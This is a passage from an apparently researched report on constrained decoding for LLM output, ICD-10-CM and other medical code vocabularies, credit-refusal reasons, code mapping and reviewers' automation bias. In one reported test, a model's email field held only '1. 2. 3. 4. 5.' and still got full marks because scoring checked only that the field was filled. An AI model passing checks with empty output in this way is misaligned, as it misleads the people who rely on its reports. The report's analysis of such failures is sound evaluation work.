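The accuracy figures include right answers in malformed output, which a program could not have used. If we count only the right answers that were usable, accuracy fell much less, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Before the constraint, 38.5% of the outputs were visibly invalid. Afterwards almost none were, but the share of valid but wrong answers had risen by 39.4 points. The constraint turned visible failures into errors that a validity check would miss, and produced no extra usable right answers. This is considerably worse than in the worked example, where more than half of the invalid answers became right.

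Accuracy fell most on arithmetic. The models found the right answer 32.2% of the time with the prompt alone, though they rarely put it in the required format, and only 5.3% of the time with the constraint. Ray suggests that small models need to write out intermediate steps, which an object with room only for the answer prevents.

One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the constraint because it had rarely produced usable JSON without it. Its usable correct answers rose by about 16 points, while its valid but wrong answers rose by 37 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would call this a success, even though an auditor relying on a validity check would now miss far more errors.

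Ray also asked one model to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without the constraint, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the constraint. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, the model turned a request for 30 minutes into an entry for 180. A calendar would accept that entry, and anyone monitoring only validity would miss the drop in accuracy.

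This result is hard to reconcile with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If all the model's entries were already valid, a mask that blocked only invalid text should have changed nothing. Ray doesn't identify the cause. The decoder may have been stricter than the validity check, for example by requiring the fields in a fixed order. It would then have blocked correct entries, which breaks the condition that the right answer must be permitted. A software fault is also possible, since SmolLM2's accuracy changed when Ray ran it with a different program.

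A test of function calls, in which a model sends a request to another program, came closer to what the proof predicts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a constraint changed accuracy by 0.0 points for models whose calls were already valid. For another model, Qwen3-8B, valid calls rose by 15.5 points but correct calls rose by only 5.5. The other 10 points are calls that now pass the format check but are still wrong.

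The next table collects these results, with Ray's in the first four rows. Where only the change is available, the table gives it in percentage points.

| Models and task | Valid | Valid and right | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, mixed questions | 61.5% → 100% | 12.0% → 11.0% | 49.5% → 88.9% |
| SmolLM2 alone, same questions | +53.2 | +15.8 | +37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mixed questions | 82.6% → 98.9% | 39.0% → 23.7% | 43.6% → 75.2% |
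| Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar entries | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% | 8.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, function calls | +15.5 | +5.5 | +10.0 |

Accuracy rose in two rows and fell in three, but valid but wrong answers increased in all five.

Constraining the output can make small models more accurate. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt into fields. Constraints made all the output valid and raised accuracy for four of the models, while the fifth was already perfect. The smaller Llama model improved from 77% to as much as 99%. Many of the original failures were trivial, such as writing a price as text instead of as a number, so the constraint only had to correct the format of a right answer. With only 14 tasks, though, one failure has a large effect on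 a model's score.

Two of the remaining failures closely resemble errors in medical coding. When Chavan asked for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search. The format required at least one action, so the output was valid but incomplete, like a list of codes for the bowel patient that omits I48.91. Another model produced both actions, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the field had been filled in.

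### The cost of asking for a format

A model may lose accuracy because the decoder blocks tokens or because the prompt specifies a particular format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated these effects in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions, first in free text and then in JSON and three other formats. For each format, they compared requesting it only in the prompt with requesting it and also enforcing it through the decoder.

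| Six open models, average over all questions and formats | Valid format | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by about 4 points, and enforcing it lowered them by less than 2 more. Lee and colleagues also looked at 72 combinations of model, test and format. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when they only asked for the format.

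A right answer counted even if the output was malformed, so these figures measure reasoning rather than usable output. They still give a rough idea of silent errors. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be well formed, enforcing the format would have raised the share of valid but wrong answers from about 24% to 41%, even though accuracy hardly changed.

The loss probably occurs because models write out less of their working when asked for a format. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of cases. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made their output much shorter or much longer. This happened about equally often with and without the mask.

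None of the three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did much worse when the prompt asked for a format, and on average they did slightly better. More recent models may have little trouble with a request for codes, though the study covered only four closed models, all smaller or faster versions. Enforcing a format could still cause problems. When the decoder made GPT-5.4 nano use XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. It did not have this problem with JSON.

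Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to constraints that make an answer more likely to be correct, as opposed to better presented. An official code list affects both correctness and presentation, because it excludes codes that cannot be right and makes the model express a clinical judgement in an unfamiliar form.

### Reason first, format later

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they constrained different parts of the output. Nguyen and colleagues proved their result for a model that had already finished reasoning. Ray's constraint applied from the first token and left no room for reasoning. Lee and colleagues let the model reason, but only in a field within the required format. A mask applied after the reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy if it permits the right answer, but a format that shortens or redirects the reasoning can change the answer. Ray's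 calendar result is the only one that doesn't fit this explanation well, because the task required hardly any reasoning.

The obvious solution is to let the model reason in free text and apply the constraint only to the final answer. Most of the researchers behind the proof had already tested this approach in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Their explanation starts from the fact that a model can reach an answer *A* to a question *q* through many different lines of reasoning *R*:

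P(*A*) = sum over all *R* of P(*A* given *R* and *q*) × P(*R* given *q*)

If the constraint applies from the beginning, the decoder removes every line of reasoning that breaks the format, even if it is sound. Applying the constraint only at the end leaves P(*R* given *q*), the probability of the reasoning given the question, unchanged.

In their method, the model writes freely until it produces the token that marks the end of its answer. The decoder then makes it add a short JSON object with the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B got 77.9% right this way, compared with 48.9% when the constraint applied throughout. Gemma2-9B improved much less, from 84.2% to 86.9%. Some of the figures for full constraints come from an earlier study by other researchers. Nguyen and colleagues found errors in that study's prompts, so part of the gap may have other causes.

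Switching to constrained output too early can reduce accuracy. In one version, an opening brace could also trigger the constraint, and models sometimes wrote one in the middle of their reasoning. This cut the reasoning short, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by more than 30%.

Lee and colleagues tested two similar solutions on the open models. When the model answered in free text and then reformatted its answer, accuracy significantly improved in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened in 2. When the model thought privately before writing its formatted answer, accuracy improved in 43 and worsened in 11. Reformatting was therefore safer, but it required a second call to the model and roughly twice as many tokens.

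A coding system can do the same by having the model describe each diagnosis in words before it chooses a code, as the models in the Mount Sinai study did. This should prevent much of the accuracy loss Ray found, but it does not restore the warning an invalid code would have given. If the model reasons that a fall in haemoglobin from 13 to 9 means acute blood-loss anaemia, it will still output D62. To keep the warning, a developer could let the model write its final code without a mask and send any invalid code to a person. The developer could also keep the mask and record how much probability it removed when the model chose the final code.

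### What a guarantee of valid codes covers

Some developers advertise valid output as a guarantee against hallucination, meaning content that a model makes up. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes a "zero-hallucination" system for ICD-10 coding. An open medical model and a table of known phrases suggest codes, and the software deletes any suggestion that fails one of five checks. The first check looks the code up in the official list. The others look for supporting text, negation (such as "no evidence of pulmonary embolism"), signs that the condition is in the past, and conflicts between codes.

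Yu proves that the system assigns only codes that exist. Every assigned code has passed the lookup, so it must be on the list. Yu calls a nonexistent code a Type I hallucination and a valid code for a condition the patient doesn't have a Type II hallucination. The proof covers only Type I. It would also hold for a program that assigned D62 to every patient or one that never assigned any codes.

Yu reports that 88% of the codes the system assigned in a test on 5,000 hospital cases were correct, so 12% were valid but wrong. The system found 82% of the reference codes and missed the rest. Because it deletes codes that fail a check, it can also turn a visible error into an omission. If the model writes a malformed code for the bowel patient's atrial fibrillation, the lookup removes it, and the final list doesn't show that the model had detected the condition.

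Yu also proves that every assigned code has supporting text "as determined by" the system's own evidence check. That check compares meanings only approximately, so the proof doesn't show that the text actually supports the code. Yu acknowledges that the checks for evidence, negation and timing reduce wrong codes but offer no guarantees.

The reported figures may also be unreliable. The share of correct codes is 92% in the abstract but 88% in the results table. For GPT-4 at one setting, the table lists 90% of the codes as correct and 18% as nonexistent, which is impossible because the total exceeds 100%.

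Another inconsistency concerns the proof that the system cannot assign nonexistent codes. Yu switched off individual checks to see how much each one contributed. With only the negation check off, 8% of the assigned codes reportedly did not exist, even though the lookup was still on and should have rejected them all. Either the software didn't work as described or the table counts something other than nonexistent codes. A proof about a design applies to a hospital's system only if the software follows that design, so the hospital should still run the final codes through a separate lookup.

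## What is lost when no code fits or when codes are translated?

A model could describe the bowel patient's blood results in a sentence, "haemoglobin fell after surgery, in keeping with acute blood loss", or with the code D62. The code records that the problem is acute and that bleeding caused it, but it leaves out the operation, the laboratory result and the words "in keeping with", which show that the model inferred the diagnosis. Without those words, a coder has no cue to look for a doctor's statement.

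American hospital bills preserve some of the timing in a separate field that records whether each condition was present when the patient arrived. They have no similar field for how sure the doctor was, so a "probable" diagnosis at discharge gets the same D62 code as a firm one. Coders in outpatient clinics can't report probable diagnoses, so the codes there omit the doctor's suspicion entirely.

These losses occur even when the vocabulary has a suitable code. More is lost when it has none, or when software translates a code into another vocabulary.

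### Catch-all codes

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, ICD-10-CM had no code for it. Hospitals used B97.29, for "other coronavirus as the cause of diseases classified elsewhere", until a dedicated code, U07.1, took effect on April 1. Using B97.29 was correct under the rules of the time, but the code also covered other coronaviruses, so a researcher can't tell from the code alone which patients had COVID-19.

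A catch-all code lets a system record a case that nobody foresaw, but it groups that case with unrelated ones. An auditor can still learn from how often a system uses such codes. If the share of patients with an "other" code rises from 2% to 5% in a month, the cause may be a new disease, a change in how doctors write their notes, or a fault that stops the model from finding the specific codes.

A falling share isn't necessarily good news. Medicare's software flags some "unspecified" codes, so a developer might adjust a model to avoid them. If the notes don't record which side of the body was affected, the model can satisfy the check only by guessing left or right. Removing catch-all codes from the permitted list would be worse, because the proof that constraints don't reduce accuracy applies only when the right answer is permitted.

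### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face the same problem when they explain a refusal. The law requires them to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, provides sample forms. The main form in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons, including "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A last line, "Other, specify", leaves room for text.

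This vocabulary is looser than ICD-10-CM because lenders may add reasons, replace them or design their own form. But under the appendix, a lender whose actual reasons are not listed does not meet the requirement by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

In September 2023 the CFPB applied this rule to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, which concerned lenders whose models use data that applicants might not expect, such as where they shop. The CFPB told lenders to change the form or use its "Other" line when the list didn't contain the real reason. It also warned against reasons that were true but too vague to be useful.

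| Actual reason | Inadequate answer | What the applicant should be told |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's profession | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | The profession |
| Too few references from banks, the only kind the lender considers | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |
| Where an existing customer shops | "Purchasing history" | Details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods |

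Suppose a lender's model refuses 300 people, 200 because of their income and 100 because of their profession. If the software can only choose from the 23 listed reasons, and profession isn't one of them, it may report income as the reason for all 300 refusals, using the official wording in every notice. A nurse who was refused because of her profession may then get a pay rise, apply again and be refused again. An auditor looking for discrimination won't see that the model uses profession.

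The missing reason appears elsewhere in the same appendix, in a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring, which lists "Type of occupation" among its reasons. A developer who loaded only the main checklist would therefore block a reason that the Bureau's forms contain.

Even an accurate notice may not tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them, because the appendix does not require lenders to explain this. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the kind of data is unfamiliar, applicants may not be able to guess what about it counted against them.

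On May 12, 2025, the Bureau withdrew this circular and an earlier one on AI, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The earlier circular, from May 2022, barred lenders from using models so complex that the lenders could not give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The Bureau said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn on April 2, 2026.

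The rule about the closest factor did not depend on the circulars and still appears in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, an unofficial copy of the regulation that the site last checked for updates on August 24, 2026. Lenders still can't just tick the nearest listed reason when none fits, but the Bureau no longer endorses the worked examples about professions and shopping. It has also announced that it is reducing its own enforcement to what the law requires, though state authorities and other federal regulators can enforce the same laws.

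According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks in Colorado must, from January 1, 2027, disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Seeing the data could expose errors that an accurate reason would not. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because its data lists three months in a job instead of three years, "Length of employment" is the true reason, but the applicant needs to see the data to find the mistake.

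As with D62, an auditor needs the underlying facts to check a ticked reason. Here, those facts are the factors the model used and how much each one counted. The "Other" line is more useful than a catch-all code in ICD-10-CM because it comes with text. If fifty applicants were refused for something the list doesn't include, the auditor can read their explanations and propose a new entry.

### How codes are translated

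Hospitals often need the same facts in more than one vocabulary. They may record findings in SNOMED CT and bill in ICD-10-CM, or compare this year's patients with those from before October 2015, when American hospitals still used the older ICD-9-CM. A mapping is a table or procedure that translates codes from one vocabulary to another.

| Type of mapping | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 285.1, acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia (ICD-9-CM) | D62, the same condition (ICD-10-CM) | The meaning stays the same |
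| One-to-many | 427.31, atrial fibrillation (ICD-9-CM) | I48.0 (paroxysmal), I48.91 (unspecified) and others | Someone has to choose |
| Many-to-one | I48.0, I48.91 and others | 427.31 | The type disappears |
| No match | Z28.310, unvaccinated for COVID-19 (ICD-10-CM) | Nothing as specific in ICD-9-CM | The software uses a broader code or none |

Atrial fibrillation shows how two reasonable translations can change meaning. Suppose the bowel patient's irregular heartbeat comes and goes, and her doctor records it as paroxysmal, for which the correct code is I48.0. A researcher who wants to compare her with patients from 2012 translates this to 427.31, the only ICD-9-CM code for atrial fibrillation. A colleague later translates the data back. Since 427.31 doesn't give the type, the safest choice is I48.91, "unspecified atrial fibrillation".

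I48.0 → 427.31 → I48.91

All three codes are valid in their own lists, and neither translation is a mistake. But an auditor who saw only the final "unspecified" code would conclude that the doctor had failed to record the type. If the records of every patient with atrial fibrillation lost the type in translation, the auditor might recommend better training for doctors whose notes were already complete.

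A table that always translated back to I48.0 would be right for this patient but wrong for others. It would also be harder to audit, because a specific code suggests that somebody had evidence for it.

### What happened when the lists changed

Many codes have no simple equivalent in a newer code set. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study by Boyd and colleagues of how ICD-9-CM codes map to ICD-10-CM, using 24,008 diagnoses billed to Illinois's Medicaid programme in 2010. For 36% of the codes, the mapping was "convoluted", meaning ambiguous or complex. A second study, which used the procedure codes of 3,290 patients from the same data, found that 55% of the mappings to the new procedure list were convoluted, 40% were simple and 5% of the codes had no match.

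These percentages measure how difficult the translation is, and they come from one state's records. In a convoluted case, a skilled coder with the patient's notes could still choose the right code, but software with only the old code could not do so reliably, because the old code doesn't contain the necessary information.

Changing vocabularies can also alter statistics when no codes are translated. In one study in the review, which covered Medicare hospital patients from 2012 to 2015, the recorded frequency of some diseases changed suddenly when hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM in the last quarter of 2015. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heart rhythms to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. Patients' health is unlikely to have changed so much in one quarter. Kusnoor and colleagues note that researchers generally haven't established how much of such shifts came from mapping,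 coding errors or changes in the codes themselves.

The clearest evidence comes from death records, because researchers could recode deaths already coded under the old list. The United States adopted ICD-10 for causes of death in 1999. To estimate the effect, Anderson and colleagues compared the old and new coding of about 1.85 million deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total. The five leading causes stayed the same, but pneumonia and influenza swapped places with diabetes, Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out. Because the deaths were the same, the new list and its rules must have caused these changes.

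Some data remain comparable after codes change. Another study followed 34 chronic conditions in a random sample of a million patients in the Veterans Affairs health system and found that diagnoses were largely consistent before and after the switch. But patients became more likely to have a recorded diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and less likely to have one of arthritis. A study of older people with serious illnesses found no significant differences in costs, use of care or deaths between patients identified with the old codes and those identified with the new ones.

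Statisticians can correct totals by coding one set of records under both lists. They divide the number of cases found with the new list by the number found with the old one, which gives the comparability ratio. Suppose the old list finds 200 cases of a disease in a sample and the new list finds 220:

comparability ratio = 220 ÷ 200 = 1.10

If the hospital had 400 cases in the last month of the old list and 452 in the first month of the new one, the apparent rise is 13%. Multiplying the old figure by 1.10 gives 440, so the real rise is probably less than 3%. Deaths related to pregnancy and childbirth in the United States also rose by 13% between 1998 and 1999, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after researchers applied the comparability ratio.

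A new edition in October can distort an auditor's monthly counts of codes in the same way. If a hospital also updates its model that month, the auditor has to compare the old and new models under the same edition. The comparability ratio corrects only the total, so it doesn't show which of the 452 cases the old list would have missed.

### Mapping inside an AI pipeline

Developers now build mappings into AI systems, where a single diagnosis may pass through several steps before it gets its final code. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) describe one such pipeline in unusual detail in *Synthetic Hospital*. They made an open collection of 1,268 invented patients for testing medical AI, based on medical exam questions. A language model, Kimi 2.5, listed the diagnoses and findings in each of 7,003 questions, and software then linked these to ICD-10-CM, SNOMED CT and LOINC.

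The model suggested an ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis. The software checked the suggestions against the official list for the 2025 fiscal year.

| Outcome | Share of 53,746 diagnosis mentions |
|---|---|
| The suggested code was on the list and billable, so the software accepted it | 83.2% |
| The software used a code whose official description matched the diagnosis name | 0.2% |
| The software used the code with the most similar description, if the similarity was at least 0.70 | 4.3% |
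| The software kept the model's code but flagged it as unvalidated | 7.3% |
| The diagnosis got no code | 5.0% |

For 83.2% of the mentions, the software's only check on the model's code was a lookup, although Park and colleagues write that it never accepts the model's code "on its own". That lookup would also have accepted most of the wrong codes GPT-4 gave in Soroush and colleagues' test.

In an exam question that Park and colleagues use as an example, a man with type 2 diabetes arrives at an emergency department with extreme thirst, frequent urination and confusion. The diagnosis is hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a dangerous rise in blood sugar, and the software validates the code E11.01. In the official list, E11.01 is for patients in a coma and E11.00 is for those who aren't. Unless the question also describes a coma, E11.01 is wrong. The pipeline also gives him E11.9, which means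 type 2 diabetes *without* complications and contradicts the first code.

Comparing the diagnosis name with the official description of the suggested code might have exposed the mismatch. The pipeline already makes this kind of comparison when the lookup fails. It uses a standard measure of how similar two pieces of text are:

similarity = 2*M* ÷ *T*

*M* is the number of characters in the stretches that match, and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. This measure can give a high score to two terms with different meanings. "Type 1 diabetes mellitus" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" have 24 characters each, including spaces, and differ in only one. Their similarity is 2 × 23 ÷ 48, or about 0.96, far above the minimum of 0.70. The software would normally choose an exact match, so it is unlikely to confuse these two. An error is more likely when the list has no exact match, because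 the best remaining candidate may have a similar name but a different meaning.

After this step, the software merges all mentions that have the same code into one diagnosis. Two rare diseases that share a catch-all "other specified" code would therefore become a single entry. The pipeline builds each patient's history from exam questions that have a diagnosis in common, so it could then combine two unrelated cases as if they involved the same illness.

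### Four passes to a SNOMED CT concept

Park and colleagues discard every SNOMED CT number the model generates, which is sensible because language models often produce nonexistent or retired ones. The software instead searches for each name in the September 2025 US edition. It makes four passes, each covering only the names still unmatched.

| Pass | How the software finds a concept | Minimum similarity | What an auditor would need |
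|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact match with a name or synonym | None needed | The original wording, the edition and any other concepts with the same name |
| 2 | From the ICD-10-CM code, for diagnoses only | None listed | The code, how the diagnosis got it, and every concept that maps to it |
| 3 | Nearly exact match | 0.95 for diagnoses, 0.90 for findings | The score and any words the software removed |
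| 4 | Closest meaning, according to a language model | 0.70 for diagnoses, 0.65 for findings | The score, the runner-up and its score, and the version of the language model |

The second pass takes an official table for translating SNOMED CT concepts into ICD-10-CM codes and uses it backwards. Many concepts can share one code, so a code often leads back to several concepts, and the software picks the one whose name is most similar to the diagnosis. Any mistake in the ICD-10-CM code carries over to the choice of concept. If the diabetic man's diagnosis had reached this pass, the software could have chosen only among concepts that map to E11.01, the code for patients in a coma. A correct concept might have been available in the third pass, but the software stops at the first pass that gives an answer.

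Before the third pass, the software removes numbers and units from the names of findings and deletes the word "history" at the end of a name. "Heart attack history" would become "heart attack", so the concept could suggest that a past event is happening now. Park and colleagues limit this loss by storing other facts with each finding, including its measured value, whether it was present or absent, and whether it was a symptom, a test result or part of the patient's history. An auditor can use these fields to restore the meaning, unless the hospital exported only the SNOMED CT numbers.

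The fourth pass relies on SapBERT, a language model that turns each medical name into a list of numbers called an embedding. Names with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The software compares the embedding **a** of the finding with the embedding **b** of every active SNOMED CT concept:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. There is always a closest concept, even when SNOMED CT has no concept for the finding, so only the minimum score makes a "no match" answer possible. A score of 0.65 doesn't mean the match has a 65% chance of being right. Someone has to check a sample of matches with that score to find out how often they are right.

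The four passes assigned a concept to 97.5% of the 36,620 findings and 88.0% of the 9,623 diagnoses. These figures measure coverage, and lowering the minimum scores would raise them even if every additional match was wrong.

The results for laboratory tests look much worse but may be more trustworthy. The software found a LOINC code for only 28.9% of 3,488 laboratory findings. Most of the rest were conclusions such as "anion-gap metabolic acidosis", which a doctor draws from several tests. LOINC codes are for tests, so there is no proper code for such conclusions, and the software left them unmatched.

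Its rules for LOINC could still produce errors. The software generates simpler versions of each name by removing words such as "elevated", "serum" and "urine", and if several codes match, it chooses the one for blood. "Urine sodium" could therefore become "sodium" and get 2951-2, the code for sodium in blood, instead of 2955-3, the code for sodium in urine. Both are valid LOINC codes. Comparing results with the usual range might reveal the error, because normal values in urine can be far outside the range for blood.

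The pipeline also links about 54,000 study cards to its diagnoses and findings, and at this step it doesn't allow new concepts. If a card mentions a disease that isn't already in the collection, the software looks for an existing name that contains the disease's name or is contained in it, and then for one with a similarity of at least 0.80. This could link a card about a general disease to a rare form of it. About 14% of the cards got no link.

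Many of these errors don't affect the benchmark's main diagnosis test, because it scores only the first three characters of an ICD-10-CM code, so E11.00 and E11.01 count as the same answer. Park and colleagues also had physicians list 119 relationships between medical concepts, and the collection contained 111 of them. This is evidence that the collection's overall structure makes medical sense, but it doesn't show how many individual codes are right. A hospital using the same method for billing or selecting study patients would need the exact codes.

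### Recording how each match was made

Each entry in Synthetic Hospital keeps the identifier of its source and the method that produced its code. This makes an audit much more efficient. Suppose the fourth pass supplied 2,000 of the 35,700 matched findings, and 20% of its matches are wrong, compared with 1% of the others. A random sample of 300 findings would include only about 17 from the fourth pass, with three or four errors among them. The auditor would find about six errors in total and might approve the whole set. An auditor who knows which pass produced each match could take all 300 from the fourth pass and find about 60 errors.

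The method alone doesn't show how close the decision was. If the best concept scored 0.71 and the next one 0.70, the software had almost no basis for choosing between them, and a person should look at both. If the next one scored 0.40, the choice was at least clear. Storing the top candidates and their scores would take little space and let a hospital raise the minimum score later without repeating the whole process.

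A mapping can also include a label for the type of match, commonly "exact", "broader", "narrower" or "related". The mapping from I48.0 to 427.31 would be labeled "broader", which would warn the next user that the doctor may have written something more specific than the old code. Software could block such a code from being translated back, or send it to a person. But the label only helps if it stays with the code, and a bill has no field for it.

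The record should also include the edition of each vocabulary and of the mapping. Park and colleagues used the 2025 list, in which I42.0 was still a complete code for dilated cardiomyopathy. Anyone who applied their output to patients discharged in November 2026 would have to find the entries mapped to I42.0 and map them again. If the record includes the edition, a program can find those entries automatically.

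None of this restores a detail that the code never contained, so the hospital has to keep the original wording. If it stores "paroxysmal atrial fibrillation" next to 427.31, anyone can recode the diagnosis as I48.0, and an auditor can see that the doctor recorded the type. The hospital can also use the original wording to apply codes that were created later. For example, it needs its notes from February 2020 to separate its COVID-19 patients from others coded B97.29.

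Institutions don't always keep the text available. The CFPB collects complaints about financial companies, and for years it published many of the complainants' own accounts. It has announced that it will stop, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, and consumer advocates warn that the public will find it harder to see patterns of misconduct. Suppose a hundred borrowers complain that a lender's AI gave them a false reason for refusing them a loan, and the database has no category for this. Their complaints would be spread across the nearest categories, and an outside researcher couldn't find them without the accounts.

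## Do human reviewers catch more errors when the output is coded?

To check the bowel patient's D62, a coder has to know what the code means and remember that a laboratory result isn't enough to justify it. No doctor diagnosed anaemia, but the coder has to search every note from the stay to confirm that and conclude that the code is wrong. The coder also has to look for conditions the model left out, and nothing on the screen points to the atrial fibrillation.

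If the model had written "haemoglobin fell after surgery, in keeping with acute blood loss", a reviewer could find the operation and the two blood results within a minute. The reviewer would probably agree with the sentence because it is medically reasonable, but that wouldn't settle whether anaemia belongs on the bill.

| What the reviewer has to do | Given D62 | Given the sentence |
|---|---|---|
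| Understand the claim | Know the code or look it up | Read it, with some medical knowledge |
| Find the evidence | Search for a doctor's diagnosis of anaemia | Find the operation and the blood results |
| Apply the rules | Apply the rule on laboratory results | Nothing, until somebody codes the sentence |
| Look for omissions | Search the record for conditions missing from the list | Search the record for conditions missing from the text |

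The sentence is easier to check than the code because it claims less. Whether reviewers catch more errors in one format or the other depends on what they do in practice.

### Coding with suggestions

Most trials in this area have tested whether an AI tool makes coders faster or more accurate. Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD, a tool for digestive diseases that suggests five to seven codes for a passage of text. Fifteen participants (coders, nurses and doctors) in Norway and Sweden each coded ten long and ten short discharge summaries, 300 in total. Each had the tool for only one of the two sets. One senior coder set the reference codes.

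The tool cut coding time by 46% on the long summaries but made no significant difference on the short ones. Accuracy was 62% without the tool and 67% with it on long summaries, and 60% without it and 70% with it on short ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the long summaries, the true effect on accuracy could plausibly range from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of about 20. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the summaries as independent although each participant coded ten in each set.

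An earlier trial in Taiwan found the reverse, with better accuracy but no time saved. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, had eight coders work first without suggestions and then with codes from an older kind of AI model. Their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time per case stayed at about 5 minutes 40 seconds. Two coders scored lower with the tool, including the one who had scored highest without it, whose F1 fell from 0.980 to 0.951.

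The coders worked on ten cases without the tool and five different cases with it, so some of the improvement may come from easier cases or from practice. One person, the most experienced coder in the group, supplied the reference coding.

*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, also Taiwanese, in which ten certified coders processed 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks, some by hand and some with one of three AI models. All three models made coders faster than working by hand, including the weakest, which had an F1 of 0.22, and the researchers report that accuracy held up. The model that saved the most time had an F1 of 0.53 on these records, compared with at least 0.75 for the most accurate one. A hospital therefore can't take time saved as a sign that the suggestions are good or that coders are checking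 them.

None of these trials planted wrong codes to see whether coders would notice. They measured the accuracy of the final coding, which depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. For a task with one right code per case:

final accuracy = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

When coders review a tool's suggested codes, final accuracy depends on how many suggestions are right, how many of the right ones the coders keep, and how many of the wrong ones they replace with the right code. Suppose coders keep every right suggestion. If the tool is right 90% of the time and they correct half of its errors, final accuracy is 95%. It is also 95% if the tool is right only 60% of the time and they correct seven-eighths of its errors. If a trial reports only final accuracy, readers can't tell how much of it came from careful review and how much from an accurate tool.

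Chen and colleagues' results are indirect evidence about *c*. Their model had an F1 of 0.715 on records from another hospital, well below the 0.922 that coders reached with its help in the trial. If the model did about as well on the trial's records, the coders must have corrected many of its errors.

### Following wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as a coder would by approving D62. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to, as a coder would by leaving out the code for atrial fibrillation.

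The experiment that comes closest to planting wrong codes used BI-RADS, the official categories radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

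| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had the mammogram in front of them and knew the vocabulary well, yet even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. An official category therefore doesn't protect reviewers from automation bias. The experiment can't show whether using one makes the bias worse, because no reader saw the same wrong advice as a written description.

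The problem may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

Other experiments have found much less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as abandoning a correct judgement after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they did so by adopting a wrong answer.

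The 0.2% lung figure is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and misleads readers in 0.2%, readers follow one in ten of its wrong answers. The BI-RADS figures cover only cases with wrong advice, so they are closer to what an auditor needs to know about a reviewer. The lung figure better describes the total harm from one accurate system.

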